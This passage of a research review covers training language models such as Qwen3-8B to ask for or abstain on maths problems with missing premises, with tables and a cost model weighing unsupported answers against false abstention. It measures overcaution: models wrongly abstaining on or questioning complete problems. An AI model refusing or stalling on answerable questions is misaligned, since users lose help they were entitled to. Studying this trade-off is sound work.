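The share of unanswerable problems in training mattered more. Tong and colleagues varied it in shorter training runs with Qwen3-8B.

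| Share of training problems missing a premise | MPB score | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Going from 10% to 30% added 15 points on MPB and lowered the score on each mathematics test by 2 or 3 points. Going from 30% to 50% added another 9 points on MPB but lowered scores by 8 points on both GSM8K and AIME, a difficult school competition.

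### Learning to ask on CRITIC-math

A request for information is useful only if it is for the missing information. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks how many 60-centimetre square tiles to buy for a living room 6 metres long. o3-mini asked for the width. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 answered 10, which is enough for only one row, and Qwen3 assumed the room was square and answered 100.

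The main problem in the CRITIC-math tests was that models asked about missing premises too rarely. When they did ask, DeepSeek R1, acting as judge, found that 86–95% of their requests addressed the gap. Explicitly inviting models to ask raised the rates for DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.7 from 21–34% to 49–56% on MATH 500 problems with a missing premise. They asked unnecessarily about at most 2.5% of the complete problems.

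Huang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to ask for missing information more often by fine-tuning the base version of Qwen3-8B on about 10,800 of DeepSeek R1's replies. They kept only correct solutions to complete problems and requests for information on incomplete ones. They trained one version on the final replies alone and another on R1's reasoning as well. The table compares both with Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size and with two versions trained on only one kind of problem.

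| Qwen3-8B version (2025 test, MATH 500) | Asked: premise missing | Asked: goal missing | Asked: complete | Complete problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on final replies | 78.4% | 94.9% | 4.1% | 73.4% |
| Trained on working and final replies | 57.4% | 62.8% | 1.2% | 80.8% |
| Alibaba's reasoning model | 51.6% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Final replies, complete problems only | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
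| Final replies, incomplete problems only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

Models can learn to ask, and in this experiment learning to ask didn't make them worse at solving. The version trained on both kinds of problem solved as many complete ones as the version trained only on complete ones. It was less accurate than Alibaba's model, probably because Alibaba trained its model much more extensively. The mix matters, since the model in the last row, which saw no complete problems in this training, learned to ask about everything.

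Adding R1's working raised the solving rate by 7 points but reduced requests about missing premises by 21 points. Requests fell even though every incomplete example ended in one, so the examples did not teach the model to answer anyway. Long working may give a model more opportunities to supply the missing premise itself. Unnecessary requests were more common on harder problems. The version trained on final replies asked about 13.2% of the complete problems from Omni-Math and 4.1% of those from MATH 500.

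### Choosing between the two errors

The best remedy depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions and how much harm an unsupported answer does. Suppose that a false abstention costs 1 unit, because the user has to ask again, and that an unsupported answer costs c units. If s is now the share of unanswerable questions in use, r is abstention recall and f is the false abstention rate, the average cost per question is

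s(1 − r)c + (1 − s)f.

If 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and c is 5, the R1 model with Judge-Then-Solve would give about 11.5 unsupported answers and abstain on about 68.4 answerable questions. The penalty would be 57.5 units for the unsupported answers and 68.4 for the abstentions, or about 126 in total. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, using the rates that Gu and colleagues measured for that model.

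| Cost per 1,000 questions | 10% unanswerable, c = 5 | 10% unanswerable, c = 1 | 2% unanswerable, c = 5 | 2% unanswerable, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 407 | 81 | 81 | 326 |
| Instruction to check first | 240 | 51 | 51 | 193 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 126 | 80 | 86 | 120 |

The instruction beats making no change in all four cases, because it causes so little false abstention. Judge-Then-Solve is better than the instruction only when unanswerable questions are common enough or unsupported answers harmful enough. For the R1 model, it is better if an unsupported answer is at least 1.8 times as harmful as a false abstention when 10% of questions are unanswerable, or about 10 times as harmful when 2% are. For Qwen3, which gained less recall from the training, the thresholds are about 6 and 30 times.

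A service that advises on drug doses might easily meet those conditions, but a homework helper might not. Mistakenly asking for more information may also be less harmful than mistakenly refusing, because the user can point out that the question already contains the answer. For a model that already abstains too often, a better choice would be a remedy that mainly reduces false abstention, such as the policy built on the commit-abstain circuit.

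This calculation leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. Based on the approximate accuracies above, the R1 model gives about 1.3 more wrong answers per 100 answerable questions with Judge-Then-Solve than with the instruction. If only 2% of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, Judge-Then-Solve prevents 7 unsupported answers but adds about 13 wrong answers to answerable questions.

A system that estimates the probability that a question is unanswerable can decide whether to abstain on each question separately. If answering an unanswerable question is c times as bad as refusing an answerable one, the system should abstain when that probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + c), or 17% if c is 5. However, an estimate tuned on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question is too high for a service where most questions are answerable. To correct it, developers multiply the odds by s ÷ (1 − s),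 where s is the share of the service's questions that are unanswerable. If c is 5, an uncorrected estimate has to exceed 64% before abstaining is worthwhile when s is 10%, and 91% when s is 2%. Developers need to estimate s from their own users' questions, because the makers of a test choose how many of its questions are unanswerable.

### Gaps that the training didn't include

Training on one kind of missing premise doesn't necessarily help with others. Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on equal amounts of unanswerable data from different sources and tested it on MPB.

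| Source of the unanswerable training problems | MPB score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TreeCut-style problems | 15.4 | 94.0% |
| SUM | 47.4 | 91.1% |
| Tong and colleagues' own problems | 51.7 | 91.5% |

Training on TreeCut-style problems raised the score by only 7 points over training on answerable problems alone. The TreeCut-style problems all lack a link in a chain, so the model may have learned to detect that particular pattern. SUM contains several kinds of flaw, including impossible conditions, and training on it carried over much better. Training on Tong and colleagues' own problems still scored 4 points higher, which may be because they resemble the test problems, since the same process produced both.

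These results, together with Shi and colleagues' gains on UMWP, suggest that training on a variety of gaps generalises to word problems written by other researchers. The results don't show how well this training works for contradictions, because each score combines several kinds of flaw.

Gu and colleagues' results are evidence that the training transfers to new subjects, since it was mostly mathematical and the test included science, history and medicine. But the published averages combine these subjects with the missing-premise problems. At least three of the four AbstentionBench parts also contain questions whose context Kirichenko and colleagues deleted, so these parts resemble the training problems more than their subjects suggest. The trained models may be especially weak on contradictory problems, because the judge used in training checked for a statement that the conditions were insufficient,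 and a model that pointed out a contradiction instead might have received no reward.

Neither Gu and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues tested their trained models on passages like those in SQuAD 2.0. The gains from fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0 don't show whether training on word problems would help with such passages. Probes transfer unevenly between mathematics and passages, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

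A direct test would be to train a model only on questions with deleted premises, then measure its recall separately on questions with contradictions, questions with missing goals, and passages with tempting wrong answers. The test should also measure how often the model wrongly abstains on the complete version of every question.
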